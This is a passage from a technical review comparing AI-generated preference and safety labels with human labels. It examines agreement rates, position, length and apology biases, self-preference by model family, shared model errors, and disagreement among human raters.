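### Items chosen because people disagreed

By contrast, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested an AI labeler mainly on disputed items. They first compared two groups of people on 209 pairs of answers from the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B, covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of labeling training, and the other was outside workers hired from the general public. Labelers could rate the first answer in a pair as better than, the same as or worse than the second. The two groups agreed on 70% of all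 pairs, and on 77% of those where neither group called a tie.

GPT-4 labeled only 85 examples, which the team had picked mainly because the two groups disagreed on them. It matched the trained group on 64% of them and the outside group on 44%. The paper's main text contrasts the 64% with the 70% from the human comparison and describes this as a drop in agreement with experts. But the two figures come from different selections of examples, and the 85 that GPT-4 labeled were deliberately chosen to be hard.

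No labeler could match both groups where their labels differed, so at least one rate had to be low. (The rates add up to 108%, so the groups must have agreed on some of the 85.) The test is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 agrees with people in general, but it suggests that when trained and untrained raters disagree, GPT-4 more often matches the trained ones.

### Newer models on preference pairs

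Models have improved greatly since 2024, but many newer benchmarks can't show whether the models' preference labels have moved closer to people's. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, separates benchmarks that score correctness from those that score agreement with human or AI judges, and places itself in the first group. A model that picks the correct solution to a math problem scores a point whether or not people would have preferred that solution. Scoring correctness is useful for testing preference models, but it differs from what RMB measures.

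In comparisons on ordinary pairs, newer models still agree with people around 75% of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts judge each of 100 samples of research plans. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini. Gemini therefore probably favored one side of the comparison more heavily, and much more of its agreement than of GPT-5's could have come from that general leaning. A majority vote of three AI labelers matched the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5 alone.

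The experts in that study also checked whether each plan met individual requirements, and the models were consistently stricter than the experts. When the experts found that a plan failed a requirement, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed plans that the experts passed. The paper attributes this to different views of partly fulfilled requirements. Strictness does little damage to a preference label if the labeler is equally strict with both answers, because the label records only which answer is better.

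*SHARD* (2026) had three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, decide which of two answers to each of 50 prompts was more helpful, or call a tie. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched their majority 76% of the time. The workers agreed moderately with each other (kappa of 0.48). With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rate could be as low as the one Lee and colleagues reported or well above 80%.

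Matters of taste seem to be at least as hard to judge. On *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, ten models picked the reference choice between 58% and 73% of the time, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest.

These results show that a current model's agreement rate on ordinary helpfulness pairs can be similar to one from 2024. They don't prove that newer labelers are no better than GPT-4 was, because the tasks and raters differ and noise in the human labels limits how high the agreement rate can go.

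*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is an exception. The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs for testing whether an answer suits a particular user's stated preferences. People scored both answers against personal rubrics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the better answers averaged 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, favored the same answer as people in 97.5% of pairs. It preferred the other answer in only nine pairs, and nearly all the remaining mismatches were ties. Its agreement rate is 22 points higher than GPT-5's on research plans, even though it is a much weaker model. Agreement on helpfulness labels can evidently reach the high nineties too if one answer in each pair is plainly better.

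### Whether a single answer breaks a rule

Many recent comparisons of AI and human labels on safety cover rubric labels, which record whether a single answer breaks a rule, or how badly. A model that assigns these labels well may still struggle to choose between two answers that both follow the rule or both break it.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models help researchers commit misconduct such as inventing data. Three people and two AI labelers judged whether answers complied with the request or refused it. The sample had 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five ways of wording the requests, and all three people labeled 997 of them. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority 90.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 91.5% of the time on the 973 answers for which it returned a usable label. Any two of the people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of answers, depending on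 the pair. The models look about as reliable as people here, but the comparison slightly favors the models because they were compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than the single person's label used to compare people with each other.

Agreement was lowest on requests that the researchers call covert, where the user gives a plausible reason and doesn't spell out the misconduct. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 77.7% of these and Claude on 76.6%. People also found them hard, and all three human labelers gave the same label on only 77.2%. Agreement with the majority was much higher on the "most covert" requests, at 96.5% for GPT-5.5 and 97.4% for Claude, so labels don't simply become less reliable as the misconduct becomes better hidden.

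The form of the request may explain this reversal. In one scenario, a researcher's training run stops before the final results are in. In the covert version, the user asks how to write up the result so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the story. An answer might mix honest and questionable advice, which makes it hard to classify. In the most covert version, the user asks the model to work out the missing final row of the results table, and the model either produces those numbers or doesn't. The two most openly worded versions follow the same pattern. Agreement was lower when users asked whether something was acceptable (87.5% for GPT-5.5) than when they asked the model to do it (93.0%). Labeling may therefore be harder mainly when it is unclear whether the answer helps with the misconduct, and how well the user hides the misconduct may matter less.

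*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of harm, in which chatbots encourage emotional dependence, for instance by flattering users or claiming human experiences. Six members of the research group labeled 90 answers, two people per answer. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Because the first test had few items for some rules, the researchers ran a larger one with 180 new answers, 20 for each of nine rules. Claude's agreement with people fell to 82.2%, while people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 79.4% and GPT-5.4 reached 71.7%.

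Agreement between AI and human labels varied widely by rule, which the average doesn't show. On fabricated personal information, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body, Claude matched people 97.5% of the time. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the three AI labelers matched them only 65% to 70% of the time. On tactics for prolonging a conversation, people agreed with each other 95% of the time, but GPT-5.4 matched them only 57.5% of the time. Each rate is based on 20 answers and is therefore imprecise, but gaps of 20 points or more are hard to dismiss as chance. A claim to have a body is visible in the text, whereas judging whether praise is excessive depends on what the user's message deserved, and people shared a sense of this that the models' labels did not reflect.

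Two other studies show how much the label format matters. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers per language rated 100 answers under the same safety policy and scoring guidelines as the AI labeler. For Hindi, kappa was 0.70 on the graded scores and rose to 0.84 when the researchers reduced them to safe or unsafe, because small disagreements about severity no longer counted.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows that a yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee good agreement. Two experts judged whether chatbots acting as counselors had given harmful replies. The AI labeler agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The labeler caught more than 90% of the replies that the experts called harmful, so much of the disagreement came from it flagging replies that the experts considered harmless. A labeler that flags too much would be safe to use for detecting possible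 harm, but in preference labeling it might favor the more cautious of two good answers.

People can also agree with each other less often than AI labelers agree with them. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three people and two small models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, rate the severity of harm in 80 samples on a five-point scale. When rating the reasoning that models write before they answer, an AI labeler and a person gave exactly the same score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people and 85.1% for the two AI labelers.

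### Is harmlessness easier to label?

On random preference pairs, agreement is only slightly higher for harmlessness than for helpfulness, by three points in Lee and colleagues' best results and by less than three in RMB. Gaps of 13 or 14 points appear when one answer is a refusal and the other is harmful, or when researchers keep only the pairs on which every rater agreed. *Personalized RewardBench* shows that agreement is just as high on equally clear-cut pairs that don't concern harmlessness. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from how the pairs were selected.

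How much people agree seems to depend more on who the raters are and what kind of item they rate than on whether they are judging harmlessness or helpfulness. The students in RMB agreed much more on harmlessness, which could mean that people have a firmer shared idea of harm than of help, giving a model a clearer target. But in Anthropic's data, a model trained on crowdworkers' labels predicted their helpfulness choices better than their harmlessness choices. In the datasets that Omar and colleagues tested, people agreed less about the safety of chatbot conversations than about which of two answers they preferred.

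AI labelers don't consistently agree with each other more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, either. Zhou and colleagues compared 19 models with GPT-4's labels for the pairs in RMB, and 17 of them matched GPT-4 less often on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83.8% of the helpfulness labels and 76.4% of the harmlessness labels. If harmlessness were simply easier to judge, most capable models should have agreed on it more.

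The evidence supports a narrower claim, that models are very good at telling a refusal from an answer that helps with something dangerous. They have no clear advantage on harmlessness when both answers are acceptable and one handles a delicate request better, and RMB suggests that they may be further behind people in those cases than on helpfulness. This is based on one 2024 model and at most 200 pairs per benchmark. A firmer answer would require testing current models on several hundred random pairs for each standard, with the same people judging both standards.

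The table separates the results by standard. Single-answer labels have their own group because their rates are not comparable with those for pairs.

| Study and AI labeler | People | Items | AI-human agreement | Human-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness or general quality, pairs** | | | | |
| Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 Large | Crowdworkers | 3,000–4,000, random | 69.1% | – |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Paid raters | 3,000–4,000, confident choices only | 78.0% | 73–77%, apparently unfiltered |
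| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Three students | Random RMB pairs | 75.4% | 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Three students | Unanimous pairs only | 84.7% | 100% by selection |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-4 | Trained staff; outside workers | 85, mostly disputed | 64%; 44% | 70% on a separate 209 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking | Three experts per item | 100 | 75.3% | – |
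| *SHARD*, Gemma 4 31B | Three crowdworkers per item | 50, random | 76% | Kappa 0.48 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, Qwen2.5-32B | Human raters | 2,830, clear-cut | 97.5% | – |
| **Harmlessness, pairs** | | | | |
| Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 Large | Crowdworkers | 3,000–4,000, random | 72.1% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Three students | Random RMB pairs | 78.0% | 86% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Three students | RewardBench, refusal against harm | 89.1% | 86%, not reported separately |
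| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 | Three students | Unanimous pairs only | 97.6% | 100% by selection |
| **Harm or rule-breaking, single answers** | | | | |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Three annotators | 997, balanced by wording | 90.8% | 90.5–93.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Six members of the research group | 180, 20 per rule | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| *Chain of Risk*, two small models | Three annotators | 80, balanced; reasoning only | 84.7% | 80.9% |
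| *MHSafeEval* | Two experts | Counseling replies | 77.9–86.8% | – |

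## Experiments on what changes an AI label

Agreement rates differ between studies partly because the AI labelers, human raters and answer pairs all differ. An experiment can isolate one cause by keeping the pair of answers fixed and changing a single thing, such as which answer comes first. If the label changes, that change caused it. The effect on agreement depends on whether people respond to the change in the same way, since biases shared by people and the AI raise agreement without improving the labels.

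### The order of the answers

An AI labeler's choice can depend on which answer it reads first, which is called position bias. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had eight open models label 1,000-pair samples of summary, helpfulness and harmlessness data, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, the models matched the human choice 63.03% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.30% of the time when it came second.

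The average understates the effect of answer order. Moving the human-preferred answer from first to second place raised agreement from about 57% to 76% on summaries and from 66% to 70% on helpfulness, but lowered it from about 68% to 59% on harmlessness. Harmlessness went the other way because its prompt asked for the *more harmful* answer, which came second when the human-preferred answer came first. On all three tasks, the models did better on average when the answer the prompt asked for came second. Overall agreement was about 72% in that order and 61% in the other.

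Llama-3.1-70B was the most extreme case. On summaries, it agreed with people 27.53% of the time when the answer they preferred came first and 93.80% when that answer came second. Two of the smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, leaned toward the first answer on summaries and helpfulness.

The usual remedy, which Lee and colleagues used, is to average the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose people prefer answer A. The labeler gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when B comes first, so each order alone favors whichever answer came first. The average is (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60, so the soft label favors A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this label trains the preference model toward a score gap of about 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 from the first order alone.

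Averaging works here because the labeler preferred A in one order more strongly than it preferred B in the other. Hard labels lose that information, since one vote for A and one for B make a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip and points out that the labeler must pick the correct answer in exactly one of the two orders, so swapping the order doesn't in itself reduce accuracy. Soft labels have a similar problem when the labeler is nearly certain that whichever answer comes first is better. If A gets 0.99 in one order and 0.02 in the other, the average is 0.505, so averaging removes the position bias but leaves almost no preference.

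Position bias can affect a large share of the data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the model's choice on 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Google's Gemma. A labeler choosing at random would reverse on only about half, so these models were following position and not just unsure.

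Lee and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of PaLM 2 by having each model compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The Large model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the Small model on 21%, and the Extra-Small model on 56%. On those pairs, the Large model nearly always picked the first summary, and the two smaller models nearly always picked the second. According to He and colleagues, the second answer may benefit from being closer to the question at the end of the prompt, but that can't explain why the Large model favored the first.

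Many newer models show much less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far one position's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, but they were also fairly rare. The median labeler reversed its choice on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 25% to 50% in earlier studies. The tests used one prompt, with the models' reasoning switched off. Qwen 3 8B reproduced its labels almost perfectly when the order stayed the same, so repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias.

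A labeler's good result on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another, so labeling each comparison in both orders is still worthwhile. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected 908 of the model's comparisons. In 794 of those, it picked the second position both times. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5.4. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, it was the only one of eight labelers with no clear lean in either of two conditions.

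Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order. He et al. had ten models score each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher-scored answer matched the human choice more often than direct comparison did for every model and task with results. For GPT-4 on harmlessness, separate scoring matched the human choice 79.08% of the time and direct comparison 55.64%, but on helpfulness the rates were almost equal, at 73.81% and 73.67%. The comparison is a little unfair to pairwise labeling because He et al. averaged the agreement rates of the two orders, while the usual remedy is to average the probabilities. Separate scores can also tie, which leaves no preference.

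Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that people sometimes favor certain positions too. This would raise agreement only if people and the labeler saw each pair in the same order and favored the same position. When researchers randomize the order for people, the two biases have no reason to favor the same response, so position bias mostly lowers agreement.

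### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 Large the same pairs with different prompts. The short instructions are only a request to choose the better answer. The detailed ones add guidance, such as definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality for summaries. Some prompts also include worked examples, and some require the model to write out its reasoning before choosing. The table gives agreement with the human labels for most combinations.

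| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

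Detailed instructions helped with summaries but made little difference to the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. Reasoning added more than a point on all three tasks when the instructions were short, but almost nothing on helpfulness and harmlessness when the instructions were detailed.

Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, where two examples raised agreement by 2.7 points. (The paper's text gives the best harmlessness prompt a gain of 1.7, but its table gives 2.7.) On summaries, eight examples cut agreement to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, Lee and colleagues tried ten different ones, one at a time, and none beat the prompt without examples. They suggest that the model could already judge summaries and helpfulness well enough that examples were a distraction. The harmlessness examples may also have clarified an awkward task, since the model again had to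 pick the more harmful answer.

Most of these differences are small. Each rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, although comparisons between prompts on the same pairs are more precise. The best rate for each task is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best prompt using the same human labels they used to measure agreement.

Sampling more explanations didn't help either. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting labels, agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with a little randomness in the sampling and to 72.8% with a lot. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations.

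People's labels also change with their instructions, as they did with the UCLA rules for television violence. Giving people and the AI labeler the same detailed rules would probably raise agreement. That would be an improvement if the rules describe what the developer wants, but it would be little evidence of what people prefer without the rules.

The labeler's size affected agreement with human judgments far more than the prompt did. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% with PaLM 2 Large to 73.8% with Small and 62.7% with Extra-Small. Position bias probably accounts for part of the drop, since the smallest model chose by position on more than half of the pairs.

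The gap between small and large labelers on preference data now looks much narrower. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B agreed with people on 81.0% of MT-Bench comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.9%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same two models scored 64.5% and 96.4%. Noise in the human labels limits how much higher the better model can score on MT-Bench. People may also miss some of the same factual errors as a small model, in which case its agreement rate overstates its accuracy.

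### Length

Researchers have long worried that AI labelers reward longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* found that the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the labeler's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 models. It concludes that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, at least under its one prompt. The correlation doesn't control for quality, and longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so even an unbiased labeler might show some positive correlation. The near-zero results are evidence against a crude preference for length, but they don't measure how a labeler treats padding.

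*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested the effect of padding. A model reworded answers to make them longer without changing the meaning, and 11 AI labelers then judged which version was safer. Most of the labelers that showed a preference favored the shorter version. Lengthening every answer from one of two competing models changed that model's win rate by no more than 2.5 points. These labelers date from 2023 and 2024, so length may never have been a large problem, at least for safety judgments.

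People seem to favor longer text. Human raters in Lee and colleagues' study preferred one set of summaries over another 71% of the time, but the summaries in the preferred set were about a quarter longer, and the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 59% at equal length. Part of that difference may reflect real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the original post. But if people reward length for its own sake, an AI labeler that does the same will agree with them more often, and removing its length bias could improve its labels while lowering its agreement rate.

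### Apologies and other stock phrases

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested phrases that often appear in safe answers. In their clearest example, the request is for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. They took an answer that supplied the tweets and made a copy with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" added to the start. The labeler had to choose the safer version or call a tie.

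The correct choice is a tie, but most labelers favored the apologetic copy. The share of pairs it won exceeded the share the original won by 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Cohere's Command R favored the original by 49 points, and its larger version, Command R Plus, was close to neutral.

Near-identical pairs exaggerate the problem because the labeler has no other difference to judge. A more realistic test compared answers from two different models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points for five of the 11 labelers and by less for most of the others. Swapping the order of the answers changed win rates by up to 29 points. A fake citation tended to make an answer look less safe, and a closing offer of further help had almost no effect.

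Agreement with people did not reveal these problems. The labelers matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. Command R Plus, which was least swayed by the apology, was at the bottom of that range, while GPT-4o mini, with a 76-point preference for the apology, reached 69%. In ordinary data, apologies mostly come with refusals, and refusals are mostly safe, so a labeler that rewards the words "I'm sorry" will often match people for the wrong reason.

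The experiment can't show whether people share this bias, because the human raters never saw the added phrases. The raters had also trained on a detailed rubric that the labelers didn't get, which may explain some of the disagreement. The early Anthropic crowdworkers described above favored evasive stock replies, so a labeler that rewards refusal phrases could well have agreed more with their labels. It's also unclear whether the effect is smaller in newer models, because *Reliability without Validity* tested them for order and length but not for added phrases.

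Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked three models, including two with opposite position biases, and took their majority vote. This panel was much less sensitive than most of the individual models, but apologies and order still affected it.

### Answers from the labeler's own family

A labeler may also favor answers written by itself or by a related model. This bias is hard to measure because a labeler from a strong family may prefer that family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues show that the obvious calculation, comparing each labeler's support for its own family with its support for the others, can be misleading. It made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's the weakest.

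They therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the labelers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen labeler and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Two researchers had also labeled some of the pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer, and taking their shared judgments into account did not reduce the effect.

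Much of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. The labelers assigned each word fragment in their own family's answers roughly twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other answers. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

Results from other 2026 tests differ on how common the effect is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every labeler ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside labelers did, and favored its family's answers by about as much. Revealing the models' names slightly weakened the effect, so hiding them offers little protection. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points higher than other models' output and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but reports that the apparent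 self-preference disappeared under proper controls. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that frontier models graded their own families leniently. The two studies that found a clear bias used comparisons or rankings, which are closer to preference labeling than scores for single answers, but their tasks and models also differed.

The risk that a labeler favors answers from its own model family depends on which models wrote them. In Anthropic's 2022 procedure, one assistant model wrote both answers, so this bias could not favor either one. The labeler could still favor an answer for its familiar wording, since one might be more predictable to it than the other. Humans can also favor what resembles them, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that recruiters prefer candidates with skills like their own. But human raters have no obvious reason to favor the labeler's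 model family, so family bias is more likely to lower their agreement with the labeler than to raise it.

### Mistakes that models share

Developers could trust the labels that several models agreed on if the models made independent mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested this independence by measuring how much more often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Their similarity score uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, but calculates expected agreement from the models' accuracies instead of from how often each model uses each label.

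Suppose two labelers are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. They must then both be right on 75% of pairs and both wrong on 15%. The higher agreement makes the labels they agree on less reliable, because one in six is wrong, compared with about one in 17 if their errors were independent.

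Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. AI labelers also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, marking answers without a key, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). For all nine labelers tested, the link between similarity and higher marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study covers models up to early 2025. It used questions with known answers, so it doesn't directly show how models err when judging preferences.

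In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to preference labeling. They had models and people compare health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Across 2,430 pairs, the average kappa was 0.445 between two models but only 0.128 between a model and the human labels. Checking the models only against each other would have shown moderate agreement and missed how little they agreed with people.

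A second dataset, covering eight Indian languages, had three human raters for each answer, so model-human agreement could be compared with agreement between people. For ratings of whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was about 0.36 both between two models and between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person, because the models applied a different standard. For ratings of whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task, the model-human correlation rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. The gap between models and people may be smaller in languages for which models have more training data.

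Averaging more models didn't fix this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the combined scores moved toward the models' shared view rather than the human one. A similar effect may explain why the panel of three AI labelers did worse than GPT-5 alone on research plans. A panel can cancel opposing biases, such as opposite position biases, but it preserves those its members share.

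## Where people disagree with each other and with the written rule

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and people who work from a written rule don't always follow it. So when an AI label differs from a human label, the rater or the rule may be at fault instead of the model, though researchers usually count the difference as the AI labeler's mistake.

### Relabeling Anthropic's preference data

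Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, checked the labels in Anthropic's public preference data. They drew 80 random pairs from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and three members of their lab who knew the dataset well relabeled them. As in the original task, the annotators decided for themselves what "better" meant, but they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", which the original workers could not.

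The three annotators' majority label contradicted the original label on 25% of pairs. On another 25%, the majority called both answers bad. The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.46.

Suppose an AI labeler shared the annotators' views exactly and guessed whenever both answers were bad. It would match the original labels on at most half of the pairs plus half of the quarter where both were bad, or about 62%. This is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. But the small preference models that Lee and colleagues trained on crowdworkers' labels predicted 72% to 76% of those labels, which is possible only if the crowdworkers' choices followed patterns. Some of the reversed labels therefore probably reflect a different standard rather than random mistakes.

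Some labels are plainly wrong. One user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions. The worker chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together. But Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed to mislabeling. In 37% the annotators had different thresholds, such as how bad an answer must be before it counts as harmful. In 29% they valued different things, and in 28% the request was a matter of taste. For example, a user wanted a program to read e-books aloud. One answer asked about budget and format, while the other recommended a program straight away, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. The paper doesn't break down the reversed labels this way, so the 2% figure doesn't show how many of those were mistakes.

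Pairs with two bad answers cause a different problem. In one such pair, both answers helped a user plan a burglary. The original workers had to pick one anyway, so whether an AI labeler agrees with their choice reveals little about how well it judges harm.

### Pairs that split people

Larger datasets also contain many pairs on which people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. They counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were split, and on 11% of all pairs some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 24% and 15%.

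The researchers read samples of the split pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, respectively, and factual errors and other defects in 14% and 24%. In about a fifth of each sample, the request was unclear and the two answers reflected different readings of it. MultiPref also includes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and 20% of its split pairs involved two different ways of refusing, which raters could disagree about even when they agreed that the model should refuse.

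An AI labeler's choices mostly didn't reflect these splits. It could call a tie, but on MultiPref it picked a winner in 73.8% of split pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner a little less often when people were split (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%). When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the labeler chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, and those labels don't show that people disagreed.

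Preference models trained on human labels had the same weakness. The gap between the scores they gave a pair's two answers was slightly worse than chance at separating strongly split pairs from agreed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Given one split pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it identified the split pair about 62% of the time, a modest improvement, and it predicted people's choices as well as the ordinary model did.

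Newer labelers may be better at detecting disagreement, at least when given an explicit way to express doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions about court opinions with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. This result may not carry over to choosing between chatbot answers, which is a different task from interpreting a judge's reasoning.

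Raters' demographics predicted part of the disagreement in the DICES safety data. Background also affects which conversations enter a dataset. Yeh and colleagues cite PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, where women and nonbinary people talked about LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people were more likely to bring up elections and travel. A narrow pool of raters can therefore leave out whole topics as well as opinions.

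### Psychiatrists with the same rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then worked alone. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a detailed description of every score.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In the version they used,

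ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. V_raters is the variation that comes from some raters being stricter than others overall, and V_rest is everything else, including a rater's particular reaction to a particular answer. An ICC of 1 would mean the scores depended only on the answer. On "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI, the ICC was 0.087, so less than 9% of the variation in scores came from the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to only 0.22. The other seven factors ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

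Interviews explained much of the disagreement about boundaries. Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A, whose scores averaged 3.8, was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are coherent, but averaging the two experts' scores gives a number that reflects neither standard.

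A rater who is equally strict with every answer lowers this type of ICC but does little harm to preference labels. C's scores would still be a poor basis for preference labels on this factor, because both answers would have a 2 in 85% of all possible pairs, and C would have no preference where A might see a clear difference. The low ICC may also partly reflect how similar the answers were on this factor, because the same amount of disagreement produces a lower ICC when the answers really differ less.

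Jafari and colleagues emphasize that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although by their own figures it was slightly greater on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was larger than chance would easily explain. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed most on some of the cases where a bad label could do the most damage. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each outlook is in the profession, but it does show that hiring experts doesn't guarantee a single reference label.

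### A change of instructions

The same pair can also get a different human label when researchers change the question. In April 2022, Anthropic asked workers only which answer was more or less harmful. In December, it told them to prefer refusals that included an explanation to equally harmless but evasive ones.

One of the models in the later tests had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another from helpfulness labels alone. The first had been far ahead on harmlessness under the old instructions, but the gap was much smaller under the new ones. Bai and colleagues suspected that the new instructions had lowered the first model's score, because it was often evasive, and raised the second's.

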